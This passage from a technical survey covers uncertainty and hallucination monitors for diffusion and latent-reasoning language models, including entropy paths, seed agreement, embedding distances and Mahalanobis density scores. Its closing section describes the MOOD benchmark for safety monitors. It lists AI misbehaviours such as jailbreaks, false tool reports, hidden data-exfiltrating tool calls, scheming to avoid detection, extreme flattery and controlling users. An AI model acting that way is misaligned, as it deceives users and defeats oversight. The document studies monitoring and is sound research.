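All four detectors get the least useful information when a model keeps the same error from beginning to end, because the entropies may then look like those of a correct answer. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that TRE may be less effective when uncertainty doesn't match factual correctness. The trained detectors could still learn which entropy paths tend to accompany errors, but they don't check the facts either.

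The detectors also need token distributions from the intermediate steps, and DeMTS needs the model's contextual embeddings as well. None of the four can run if a provider returns only text, or text with log-probabilities for the finished answer. The detectors suit an operator who runs the model or a provider that monitors its own service.

### What LangFlow and ELF make available at each step

In an embedding-space model, there are no masked positions to fill. LangFlow starts with a random vector at every position and gradually turns these vectors into token embeddings. Each intermediate state is a mixture of signal and noise:

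$$z_\gamma = \alpha_\gamma z + \sigma_\gamma\epsilon$$

Here $z$ contains the clean token embeddings, $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise, and $\gamma$ is the logarithm of the noise-to-signal ratio. The weights $\alpha_\gamma$ and $\sigma_\gamma$ depend on $\gamma$, which falls as generation proceeds.

Although the state is continuous, LangFlow's network outputs a probability for every token at every position. Chen and colleagues trained it to predict the original tokens from embeddings with different amounts of noise. During generation, LangFlow averages the token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, much as Soft Thinking does, and moves the noisy vectors part of the way towards that average. After the last step, it picks the most probable token at each position.

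A monitor with access to the network could therefore fill in the same kind of entropy table as for a masked model. An operator could train TraceDet or DynHD on such tables, and DeMTS too if the network's contextual embeddings were available. TRE would need a change, because LangFlow doesn't fix any token before the end. It could instead use the entropy at the step where a position's most probable token last changes.

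LangFlow's noise schedule could even serve as a simple expected path. Chen and colleagues found that the average entropy $H$ over all positions closely follows this curve:

$$H(\gamma) = H_\infty\exp\left(-e^{-(\gamma-\mu)/b}\right)$$

$H_\infty$ is the average entropy for pure noise, and $\mu$ and $b$ set the position and width of the curve. The generating steps are spaced so that each one reduces the average entropy by the same amount. The expected entropy therefore falls in a straight line, reaching half its starting value at the halfway step. A monitor could flag texts whose entropy stays well above this line. However, the line describes real text with added noise rather than correct answers, and unlike DynHD's expected path, it doesn't depend on the question.

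If the table of entropies contains a useful signal, it is probably in the middle steps. Early on, the entropies are high for every text because the noisy vectors are compatible with many tokens. Near the end, they should be low for nearly every text because the vectors are almost clean embeddings. As with CALM's decoder, low entropy at the final step doesn't mean that the model would produce the same answer again.

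ELF, an embedding-space model from May 2026, turns its vectors into tokens only at the end and isn't trained to predict tokens at each step. A monitor could record the current vectors, the model's estimate of the clean vectors and how far that estimate moves between steps. It could also get provisional tokens by applying the final conversion to an intermediate estimate. But if the conversion step was trained only on nearly finished vectors, its probabilities for earlier vectors may mean very little.

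### Why the probability of a finished text is hard to compute

Even a masked model, which has token probabilities at every step, has no simple probability for the whole text. Suppose it writes "New York" one token at a time and chooses the order at random. If it starts with "New", the probabilities are 0.5 for "New" and then 0.9 for "York", which multiply to 0.45. If it starts with "York", they are 0.4 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.38. The probability of the text is the average, 0.415.

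Real models aren't perfectly consistent, so they can give different products for the two orders, and one order isn't enough. A text of 64 tokens has about $10^{89}$ possible orders, so researchers estimate the likelihood by masking the finished text at random many times. Chang and colleagues report that a stable estimate typically requires at least 128 such samples per text. Their estimates for LLaDA made a poor detector, and those for Dream often diverged to infinity, so the table has no perplexity result for Dream.

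Embedding-space models have a different problem, because many starting vectors lead to the same tokens. For example, a generator might start from a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution and answer 1932 whenever that number is above 0.5. The probability of 1932 is then 31%. If one run starts at 1.2, the noise density at that point is 0.19, but this doesn't show how many other starting points give the same answer. Finding the probability requires knowing where the boundary is and integrating the density above it. In a real model, the starting noise consists of thousands of numbers, and the boundaries between texts have no simple formula.

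### LangFlow's estimate of perplexity

Chen and colleagues don't compute this probability exactly, but they derive a lower bound on its logarithm. They generate text by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which moves each starting vector along a fixed path. The path also runs backwards, so every final vector has exactly one starting point. For a text $x$, the bound has this general form:

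$$\ln P(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z_a\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln p(z_a) + \ln P(x\mid z_a) - \ln q(z_a\mid x)\right]$$

The calculation works as follows:

1. Convert the text into token embeddings and add a little noise, which gives a vector $z_a$. The distribution of these slightly noisy vectors is $q$.
2. Run the ODE backwards from $z_a$ to the noise level at which generation starts.
3. Look up the density of that starting vector under the Gaussian distribution, and correct it for how much the path stretches or compresses the surrounding space. The result is the density $p(z_a)$.
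4. Combine this with $P(x\mid z_a)$, the probability that the network gives to the text's tokens when it reads $z_a$, and with the density of $z_a$ under $q$.
5. Average the result over the possible choices of $z_a$.

The result can't exceed the true log-probability, because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. It therefore gives an upper bound on perplexity. The bound applies to a slightly modified generator, which samples the final tokens from the network's probabilities instead of always picking the most probable ones.

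On LM1B, this method gave a perplexity of 30.0 for LangFlow, compared with 22.8 for an ordinary Transformer. LangFlow feeds each prediction back into the network at the next step, and the calculation that gave 30.0 left this feedback out when measuring stretching. Including it raises the perplexity to 45.3, a difference of 0.41 nats per token, or about 53 nats for a text of 128 tokens.

In principle, a monitor could use the method to score a single output, since the bound holds for each text separately. Chen and colleagues report the bound only as an average over validation data. For individual texts, the gap between the bound and the true log-probability is unknown and may vary from text to text. Suppose two texts have true log-probabilities of −100 and −103, and their bounds are 5 and 1 nats too low. The bounds are then −105 and −104, so the monitor would rank the more probable text lower.

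The calculation also requires access to the model, another pass through all the steps, and an estimate of the stretching at each one. To score answers, an operator would need a version that keeps the question fixed and measures only the answer's probability. Even an exact value would have perplexity's usual limits as a sign of false content.

### Where the variation between seeds comes from

A much simpler method is to generate the text again with a different seed (the number that initializes the random number generator) and compare the results. This doesn't require probabilities or access to the model's internals, so it works for LangFlow, ELF and masked models.

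With LangFlow's ODE solver, all the variation comes from the starting noise, so two runs with the same starting noise produce the same text. Chen and colleagues also tried a stochastic solver, based on a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds new noise at every step, so runs with the same starting noise can produce different texts.

In both cases, the noise is part of how the model normally generates text, so agreement between seeds estimates an answer's probability under the model and solver in use. Agreement under the noise added to Coconut doesn't estimate this probability, because Coconut normally runs without that noise.

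Masked models get their variation from sampling tokens and, in some settings, from choosing at random which positions to mask again. If the system always takes the most probable token and keeps the positions with the highest confidence, every seed gives the same text, so an operator has to turn on sampling before comparing answers.

The solver can affect how much the answers vary. LangFlow's generative perplexity on LM1B was 92.3 with the ODE solver and 59.4 with the SDE solver. Chen and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.9 with the SDE, which may explain part of the difference. Generative perplexity also falls when a generator produces less varied text, so the SDE texts may agree with each other more often. As with CALM, an alarm threshold is valid only for the sampling settings used to choose it, which here include the solver and the number of steps.

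A stochastic solver also allows several different continuations from one saved intermediate state, whereas the ODE would produce the same continuation every time. Eight continuations that share the first half of the steps take 4.5 times the computation of one text instead of eight. However, they also share whatever was fixed in the first half. If that included a year, all eight would give the same year, even though new starting noise might have produced a different one.

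### Comparing the texts from different seeds

The finished outputs are ordinary text, so a monitor can group them by meaning and use the counting version of semantic entropy, or check the delivered answer against the others with SelfCheckGPT. The closest evidence for this approach comes from LLaDA and Dream, where semantic entropy and lexical similarity performed modestly. Chen and colleagues didn't test either method on LangFlow, where the results might differ because the variation comes from a different source.

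Incomplete outputs, such as Dream's blank replies, could mislead this kind of monitor. Ten blank outputs would form one cluster with a semantic entropy of zero, so the monitor should count blank and cut-off outputs separately and compare only the rest.

An operator could also compare the final vectors from different seeds without turning them into text, which would be faster but probably much less useful. "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932" give the same answer, but the year is the fourth word in one and the fifth in the other, so comparing them position by position would show a large difference. Changing 1932 to 1930 in the same sentence would affect only one position. Averaging over positions would therefore make the two correct answers look less consistent than the two contradictory ones.

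### How late the text stops changing

A monitor can also look for instability within a single run. For LangFlow, it could record the most probable token at each position after every step and note when that token last changes. If most of a sentence settles by step 40 of 128 but the year alternates between 1930 and 1932 until step 120, the year is worth checking. For a model like ELF, the monitor could measure how far the estimated clean vectors still move in the last quarter of the steps. Chen and colleagues didn't test either of these proposed signals.

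Research on masked models suggests that the timing of changes in a prediction may help detect errors. Qian and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reached correct answers at intermediate steps and later replaced them with wrong ones. In such cases, a late change would be a useful warning. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found in *CreditDecoding* that masked models often predict the right token several steps before they are confident enough to keep it. A monitor should therefore record when the prediction last changes rather than when the model commits to it, since a late commitment can follow a long period of stable predictions.

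The step at which a text settles also depends on the noise schedule. When Chen and colleagues measured LangFlow's prediction loss on a uniform time scale from pure noise to clean text, the loss was nearly zero after the first fifth. With equally spaced steps, almost every text would therefore seem to settle early. Their schedule puts more steps in the noisy region, so the same drop in loss would occur at a much later step. To compare runs with different schedules, a monitor should record the noise level at which the prediction settles instead of the step number.

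Late changes can be harmless, because a model may switch between two good wordings until the end of the run. A monitor that flags late changes also misses any error that the model keeps throughout the run.

Sudoku would be a convenient first test of both signals. Chen and colleagues' best version of LangFlow solved 76.0% of 2,000 hard puzzles, leaving 480 wrong solutions that a program can identify without a human or language-model judge. If wrong solutions settled later or varied more between seeds, the signals would be worth trying on factual questions. They might still fail there, because a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, while a factual answer also depends on what the model learned in training.

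## Distance from a generated vector to valid embeddings

An embedding-space generator has to turn its final vectors into tokens, and every token has a known embedding. A monitor with access to the vectors can measure the distance from each one to the nearest token embedding. This method requires only one run of the generator and no token probabilities.

### Distance and margin

The token embedding table has one row $e_v$ for each token $v$. For a generated vector $z$, let $d_1$ be the distance to the nearest row and $d_2$ the distance to the second-nearest. The margin is the difference between them:

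$$d_1 = \min_v \lVert z - e_v\rVert, \qquad m = d_2 - d_1$$

A large distance means the vector is unlike any token, while a small margin means two tokens fit it almost equally well. Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings, with "1930" at (0, 0), "1932" at (1, 0) and "bridge" at (0, 4).

| Generated vector | To "1930" | To "1932" | To "bridge" | Nearest distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
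| (0.45, 0) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 4.03 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Both vectors decode to "1930". The second is riskier by distance but safer by margin. Its margin equals the distance between the two rows, which is the largest margin possible. A vector exactly on "1930" has the same margin, so a monitor that used only the margin would miss the second vector.

Finding the nearest valid embedding requires comparing the vector with every row of the embedding table. *Reviser* (2026) describes this as at most one matrix product with the vocabulary per step. With 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per embedding, that is about 38 million multiplications per position, roughly what an ordinary model with the same vocabulary and embedding size needs to compute its logits. A generator that picks the nearest token at the end already makes this comparison once.

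### Rounding errors in Diffusion-LM

The idea comes from a fault in an early embedding-space model. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, trained a diffusion model together with its word embeddings. The last step, called rounding, picks the most probable word for each vector. Ideally, each vector would lie exactly on a word's embedding before rounding, but in practice the vectors often did not.

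Li and colleagues thought the training loss was partly to blame, because only the terms for the last, least noisy steps required the vectors to land on a word. They changed the loss so that the model predicts the clean embeddings at every noise level. They also introduced the clamping trick, which replaces each predicted vector with the nearest word embedding before the next step adds noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\;\mathrm{Clamp}\big(f(x_t,t)\big) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

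Here $f(x_t,t)$ is the model's estimate of the clean embeddings, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Both changes repair the generator. Using the remaining distance as an alarm is a separate proposal, and the monitor would have to measure that distance before clamping. In the example, clamping moves (0.45, 0) to (0, 0), which removes any sign that "1932" was almost as close.

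Clamping also affects monitors that compare texts generated from different seeds. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that clamping improves quality but greatly reduces variety, because the model settles on a particular text earlier. The texts may then agree more often without being more accurate. To recover some of the variety, the paper proposes choosing the embedding at random, favoring nearer ones.

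### Rounding in later models

Some later work kept the nearest-embedding step and tried to make it more precise. For example, *Quantized Embedding Vectors for Controllable Diffusion Language Models* (2024) reduces rounding errors by using quantized embeddings, which can take only a limited set of values.

LangFlow instead predicts token probabilities at every step and averages the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The distance from this average to the nearest token embedding is mostly a less accurate measure of the uncertainty already available from the probabilities. Suppose the embeddings of "1930" and "1932" are 1 apart, and those of "1930" and "bridge" are 4 apart. If the model is evenly split between the two tokens, the average is 0.5 from each embedding in the first pair and 2 from each in the second, although the entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases. Distance therefore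 understates uncertainty between tokens with similar embeddings, which probably include many pairs of years or names.

Another option is to pick the final token at random, with probabilities that depend on distance. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026), a theoretical study, analyses a sampler of this type. If the remaining noise has variance $u$ and all tokens are equally likely beforehand, the odds of the nearest token against the second-nearest are:

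$$\exp\left(\frac{d_2^2-d_1^2}{2u}\right)$$

With $u = 0.25$, the odds are 1.2 to 1 for the vector at (0.45, 0) but about 1.2 million to 1 for the one at (−3, 0). These probabilities compare tokens only with each other and don't measure how far the vector is from them, so one token can get a probability near 1 even when the vector is far from every token.

### Latent reasoning vectors are normally far from tokens

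Coconut feeds its last hidden state back as the next input, and nothing requires that vector to resemble a token embedding. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang et al., 2025) compared the last-layer hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with its token embeddings on GSM8K. The two sets were clearly separate and had different means and variances. A 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar separation on harder mathematics problems. Neither model had been trained to reason in vectors, so the results describe models before Coconut training.

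In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how far each reasoning vector in trained Coconut models was from the center of the vocabulary (the average of all token embeddings) and how far apart the reasoning vectors were on average.

| Coconut model | Distance to vocabulary center | Distance between vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 latent step | 36.20 | 20.30 |
| 2 latent steps | 28.82 | 23.46 |
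| 4 latent steps | 27.83 | 27.56 |
| 5 latent steps | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| 5 latent steps, failed training | 39.39 | 4.21 |
| 5 latent steps, with SIM-CoT training | 29.80 | 32.81 |

The vectors in the failed model, whose accuracy fell to 12.5%, had drifted away from the vocabulary embeddings, but those in the working model with one latent step were almost as far away. The distance between the vectors for different reasoning steps distinguished the failed model much more clearly, because those vectors had become nearly identical. Both measures are averages over a whole model, so the table shows how to recognize a failed training run but doesn't show how to detect a single wrong answer.

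A vector's distance from the center of the token embeddings limits how close it can be to any token, but doesn't give its exact distance to the nearest one. If every token lay within 5 of the center, a vector 28 from the center would be at least 23 from every token.

A large distance doesn't necessarily hurt accuracy. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) trained Llama models of different sizes and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems. Coconut averaged 50.3% with the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 50.5% for written reasoning, but 41.5% with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 61.7%. They attribute such failures to the mismatch between hidden states and input embeddings, which they expect to be greater in models that use separate tables for input and output, as the 8-billion-parameter model does.

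One measure of the mismatch is the distance from the generated vector to the convex hull of the token embeddings, which contains every weighted average of them. This suits soft tokens better than the distance to the nearest row of the embedding matrix. For example, an equal mixture of "1930" and "bridge" is at a distance of 2 from each token's embedding, but its distance to the hull is 0 because it lies inside. *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) notes that a soft token generally matches no single embedding but can still support coherent reasoning.

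Liu and colleagues reduce the mismatch by mixing the hidden state (weight $\alpha$) with a probability-weighted average of token embeddings (weight $1-\alpha$). The mixed vector is at most $\alpha$ times as far from the hull as the hidden state was. Removing this step lowered average accuracy by 8.0 percentage points at 3 billion parameters and 23.5 at 8 billion. This supports using the distance to the hull when designing a model, but they didn't test that distance as an alarm for individual answers.

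Distance also gives every direction equal weight, while the model may depend on only a few. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that reasoning vectors often influence the answer mainly through a small number of directions. A small shift in one of those directions could therefore change the answer when a large shift elsewhere might not. When they removed all of Coconut's reasoning vectors, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the planning task ProsQA. An alarm about the vectors would therefore probably reveal little about the answers on ProsQA.

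For these models, the model's own earlier reasoning vectors are a more sensible reference than valid embeddings. *A\*-Thought-V2* (2026) reports that when a model based on Qwen3.5-9B solved competition problems, the hidden states at its latent steps formed a compact cluster, separate from the hidden states for text. A monitor could use a density method such as Mahalanobis distance to flag vectors outside that cluster.

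### CALM: noise that the decoder tolerates

CALM has no table to search, because each vector stands for a chunk of four tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a table of all possible chunks would need about $10^{18}$ rows.

An operator could instead use a decode-and-re-encode check. The monitor decodes the vector into tokens, encodes those tokens again, and measures how far the new vector is from the original. With $g$ as the decoder and $\mu$ as the mean vector that the encoder outputs for a chunk, the distance is:

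$$r(z) = \lVert z - \mu(g(z))\rVert$$

This check is a proposal, but figures from Shao and colleagues show what its normal values would be. Their encoder adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each of 128 dimensions, and the decoder still recovers more than 99.9% of the tokens. A noisy vector's typical distance from the mean is $0.3\sqrt{128}$, or about 3.4, and roughly 95% of these distances should fall between 3.0 and 3.8. A threshold of 1 would therefore flag practically every vector, including those encoded from real text.

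The operator also has to set a new threshold for each autoencoder, because a distance that is harmless in one can cause a decoding failure in another. Shao and colleagues found that ten dimensions were enough to reconstruct four tokens accurately when they trained only for reconstruction. But a small error in that space could make the decoder output completely unrelated tokens, so they added noise and other regularization during training.

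For CALM, Du and Ma measured the gap between the decoder's two highest logits. This gap may be a better warning than distance because it serves as the margin.

An odd vector also does less lasting damage in CALM than in Coconut, because CALM's next step starts from the decoded tokens.

### Large Concept Models and SONAR-LLM

Some generators, such as the Large Concept Models Meta introduced in 2024, predict a vector for a whole sentence. These vectors lie in SONAR, an embedding space for sentences in 200 languages, and a decoder turns each predicted vector back into text. As Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) explain in *SONAR-LLM*, Meta trained versions with mean squared error and with diffusion, neither of which gives a probability for each token.

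The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average of all the sentences that might come next, and that average may not correspond to any sensible sentence. This may be one reason the squared-error version did worst when Dragunov and colleagues compared models on children's stories. GPT-4o rated its grammar 2.1, compared with 3.9 for the diffusion version and 9.1 for an ordinary language model.

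Their own model, SONAR-LLM, had a grammar rating of 7.1. It also predicts one sentence embedding at a time, but its training loss depends on the tokens. The model predicts an embedding $\hat e_t$ from the embeddings of the earlier sentences. SONAR's decoder, which stays fixed during training, then gives a probability to each token of the real next sentence $s$:

$$\ln p(s \mid e_{<t}) = \sum_i \ln p_D(s_i \mid \hat e_t, s_{<i})$$

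Training adjusts the model that predicts the embedding to raise this log-probability. Unlike CALM, SONAR-LLM predicts exactly one vector for a given context. With no other vectors to average over, the decoder's probabilities for the sentence are also the model's. An operator of SONAR-LLM could therefore compute perplexity.

A decode-and-re-encode check would also work with sentence embeddings and would take one extra pass through the encoder. Nobody appears to have published a test of it. The operator would first have to run it on real sentences of different lengths, because decoding and re-encoding may not reproduce even their embeddings exactly. The check could raise additional false alarms on SONAR-LLM, which is trained to produce vectors that decode into the right tokens, whether or not they match the encoder's embedding of the sentence.

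SONAR-LLM already uses one distance threshold. It stops generating text when the cosine similarity between its predicted vector and the embedding of "End of sequence." exceeds 0.98. Detecting this stopping point is easier than monitoring because the target is a single known sentence.

Exact numbers are a particular weakness. On the task of finding a number in a long text, a SONAR-LLM with 1.3 billion parameters was right 21.6% of the time with a fixed decoder and 41% when the decoder was also trained. If sentences that differ by one digit have similar embeddings, decoding a vector and re-encoding the result may change it very little even when the decoder has picked the wrong number.

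### False sentences with valid embeddings

A distance check can reveal a vector that doesn't decode cleanly or is unlike any real text, but it can't reveal an ordinary false sentence. If a bridge opened in 1930, "The bridge opened in 1932" still has a valid embedding, and a generated vector that matches it exactly has a distance of zero. The same is true of a four-token chunk with the wrong year in CALM, or of the token "1932" in Diffusion-LM.

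To find false content in an embedding space, a monitor needs a reference that contains the facts. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, use a collection of trusted documents. They store the SONAR embedding of each sentence and the step from it to the next sentence. To check a new pair of sentences, the monitor finds up to ten stored sentences close to the first one and averages their steps, giving closer sentences more weight. It then compares the new step $D$ with that average $\mu$:

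$$\zeta = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j\in K}\lvert D_j-\mu_j\rvert\,/\,\sigma_j$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the spread of the stored steps in dimension $j$, and $K$ is the set of the 50 dimensions, out of 1,024, with the largest differences. A high score means the second sentence doesn't follow the first as expected from the documents.

In a controlled test, a language model rewrote sentence pairs from US federal regulations, either keeping or changing their meaning. The monitor judged half of the pairs and marked the rest as unsure. Its F1 for detecting changed meanings was 0.978, compared with 0.980 for the distance to the nearest stored step alone. Kersting and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same pairs, so both figures may be slightly too high.

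The rewrites may also have been unusually easy to detect. One changed a rule about fees to mention "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances", which is odd as well as unsupported. In the examples given, the rewrites kept the first sentence from the regulations unchanged, so the monitor could find the original continuation directly.

In a second test, which used real answers, GPT-OSS-20B answered questions about the 2016 regulations without seeing them, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers against the source. The average score was 1.23 for supported answers and 1.58 for contradicted ones. When the method gave a verdict on half of the answers, its precision was 92%, recall 78% and F1 84%. A standard search for similar sentence pairs, scored by cosine distance, reached an F1 of about 86%.

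Both results are weak, because 714 of the 829 answers in this test were unsupported or contradicted. Flagging every answer would have given a precision of 86% and an F1 of 93%. This comparison is approximate, because the half that received a verdict may have had a different mix. Showing whether the score is useful as an alarm would require a test set with many more correct answers.

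## Density of hidden states as an anomaly signal

A monitor can also compare a model's hidden states with ones recorded during ordinary use. Density methods estimate how common similar states were in this reference set, and flag a state if similar ones were rare. They measure how unfamiliar a case is, so their usefulness depends on how often unfamiliar cases are also bad.

### Mahalanobis, relative and nearest-neighbour distance

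To use Mahalanobis distance, an operator runs the model on a reference set of ordinary cases, records a hidden state for each, and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these vectors. The squared distance of a new hidden state $h$ is:

$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, which were uncorrelated and had means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula divides each squared deviation by its variance, so the squared distance is 4/4 = 1 for the point (2, 0) and 4/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2). Both points are a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but that is one standard deviation in the first direction and four in the second.

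The operator fits a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the reference data. A larger distance means that a hidden state has a lower density under this distribution. This density is not the probability of any text, so the method needs access to hidden states and a reference set, but no token probabilities.

The reference set has to be large. Each hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so the covariance matrix has no inverse with fewer than 4,097 reference cases. With fewer cases, the operator has to compress the hidden states first or add a small amount to every variance.

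Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a broad background corpus, such as a large collection of web pages:

$$D^2_{\text{rel}}(h) = D^2(h) - D_0^2(h)$$

Here $D_0$ uses the mean and covariance of the background. Suppose one answer has a squared distance of 60 from the task's data and 55 from the background, and another has 40 and 10. The plain distance ranks the first answer as less familiar, but the relative distances are 5 and 30, which reverses the order. The first answer may contain a symbol that is rare everywhere, while the second resembles ordinary web text but doesn't fit the task.

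Nearest-neighbour distance is the Euclidean distance from $h$ to the closest reference vector. Using the $k$-th closest vector instead reduces the influence of a single odd reference case. This method doesn't assume the data have a particular shape, but the operator has to store the reference vectors and search them for every new score.

### One cluster or several

Researchers first used Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar images and later applied it to text classifiers, according to *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025). Ren and colleagues applied relative Mahalanobis distance to text generation in 2022. Their work included selective generation, in which a system delivers outputs with low risk scores and withholds the rest.

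Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object in *RAINPROOF* that the method assumes generated text forms one cluster, when it forms several. For a classifier, an operator can fit a separate mean to each class, which makes detection work much better. Text generation has no fixed list of classes, and treating every token as its own class would be impractical.

Mahalanobis distance can miss an anomaly when the reference values form separate clusters. Suppose, in one dimension, that half of the values lie near −5 and half near 5, with a variance of 0.25 in each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 25.25. A new value of 0 therefore has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, while an ordinary value of 5 has a squared distance of 0.99. Nearest-neighbour distance ranks the two values correctly, because 0 is far from every reference value and 5 is close to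 many. Fitting a separate mean to each cluster would also work if the operator could find the clusters.

Darrin and colleagues also found that anomaly detectors can withhold good translations and let bad ones through. They tested translation systems on closely related languages, such as Catalan text given to a Spanish model, and on unfamiliar subjects such as medicine. A system can handle some unfamiliar inputs well, so withholding all of them can lower the average quality of the translations it delivers. Their own detector does better on this measure, but it needs the model's token distributions.

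### Token-level scores for truthfulness

Earlier density methods averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer and computed one distance for that average. Vazhentsev and colleagues compute a distance for each token first and then average the distances. Averaging the hidden states first can cancel out deviations in opposite directions. With the variances of 4 and 0.25 from the first example, tokens at (0, 2) and (0, −2) average to (0, 0), which has a distance of 0. The tokens' squared distances are both 16, so the token-level score is 16.

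They also build the reference set only from answers that pass a quality check. Depending on the dataset, an answer must either match the correct one exactly or score high enough on AlignScore, a model that estimates how well one text supports another. This selection made the largest difference on MedQUAD (medical questions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

The most useful layer varies between tasks, though it is usually in the middle of the model. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore compute the average distance at every layer, compress the results to ten numbers, and train a linear regression to predict the answer's quality from them. The regression learns from labelled answers which distances tend to accompany errors, so the final score no longer measures unfamiliarity alone.

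They evaluate the scores by the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves when a system withholds the riskiest answers first. The ratio is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The density scores use relative Mahalanobis distance, and the last column gives results for a text-only method that compares five sampled answers by meaning.

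| Dataset | Density scores | Density scores and answer probability | Answer probability | Comparison of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQUAD, medical questions | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.356 | 0.162 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.380 | 0.357 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.405 | 0.224 |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.582 | 0.446 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.156 |
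| TriviaQA, short factual answers | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.687 | 0.714 |

The density scores, which don't use token probabilities, beat the answer's probability on three of these datasets and came close on two more. They did much worse on TriviaQA. A wrong name in a short answer may produce a hidden state similar to the right one's, while repeated samples can still reveal the model's uncertainty about the name.

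The density scores were also weak at finding individual false claims in longer texts. On claims written by Mistral 7B, they had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.620 for the claims' token probabilities and 0.716 for a more elaborate method that uses probabilities. Combining the density scores with that method raised the AUROC to 0.750, so the scores added some information.

A regression trained on some tasks may not work on others. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a regression that also uses the answer's probability. Its score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122 when they left TruthfulQA out of the training data, below the 0.277 that the probability scored alone. They don't report this test for density scores without probabilities.

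### How well unfamiliarity predicts hallucination

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) found that simple density scores were useless or misleading as hallucination detectors. In a broader comparison, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, they tested 46 scores on Mistral-7B-Instruct and two Llama 2 chat models. They averaged each answer's hidden states before computing the distance, the approach that Vazhentsev and colleagues had abandoned. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models. In the last column, an error means the model accepted a question about something that doesn't exist.

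| Score | Answers based on a given text | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Answer probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Number of tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

An AUROC of 0.27 means the hallucinated answer was closer to the reference data than the faithful one in 73% of pairs. Reversing the score would turn 0.27 into 0.73 but leave short factual answers at chance.

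Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers may not look unusual because they come from the same generator as the correct ones. This could explain results near 0.5, but results far below it probably have other causes. The reference data came from each task's training questions, and between 57% and 96% of the test answers were wrong, depending on the task and model. If the training answers were wrong about as often, most of the reference set consisted of errors, and a small distance meant that an answer resembled typical errors.

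Answer length may also have contributed. An average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few, so long answers tend to lie closer to the mean. On the task with a given text, long answers were also wrong more often. For Llama 2 13B, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest.

The reference sets were also small, with 1,000 questions for hidden states of at least 4,096 dimensions. One of the tested scores averages an answer's percentile rank by perplexity with its percentile rank by Mahalanobis distance. To two decimal places, its average AUROC equalled that of perplexity alone on all four tasks. This would happen if nearly every new answer had a larger Mahalanobis distance than all the reference answers, because nearly all new answers would then have the same distance rank and only perplexity would separate them.

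These results are strong evidence against using whole-answer distances with an unfiltered reference set. They don't rule out the token-level method, which Agnimo and colleagues didn't test. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that whole-answer distances were usually no better than withholding answers at random.

### MOOD: failures that the guard model never saw

Density methods may be better suited to detecting unfamiliar behaviour than false facts. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which measures whether monitors can catch harmful or deceptive behaviour of a kind missing from their training data.

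The usual monitor for such behaviour is a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Existing guard models have already learned from vast safety datasets, so researchers can't easily find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues solve this by training their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations, from which they deliberately exclude seven kinds of failure:

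- jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with a harmful request
- false reports about tools, such as claiming that a failed call succeeded
- hidden tool calls, such as secretly emailing a user's data to someone else
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the written reasoning contains a harmful plan and ways to avoid detection
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user.

Feng and colleagues check the separation with a language-model judge. The judge flagged occasional matches for the excluded behaviours in the training data, which they mostly attribute to its mistakes.

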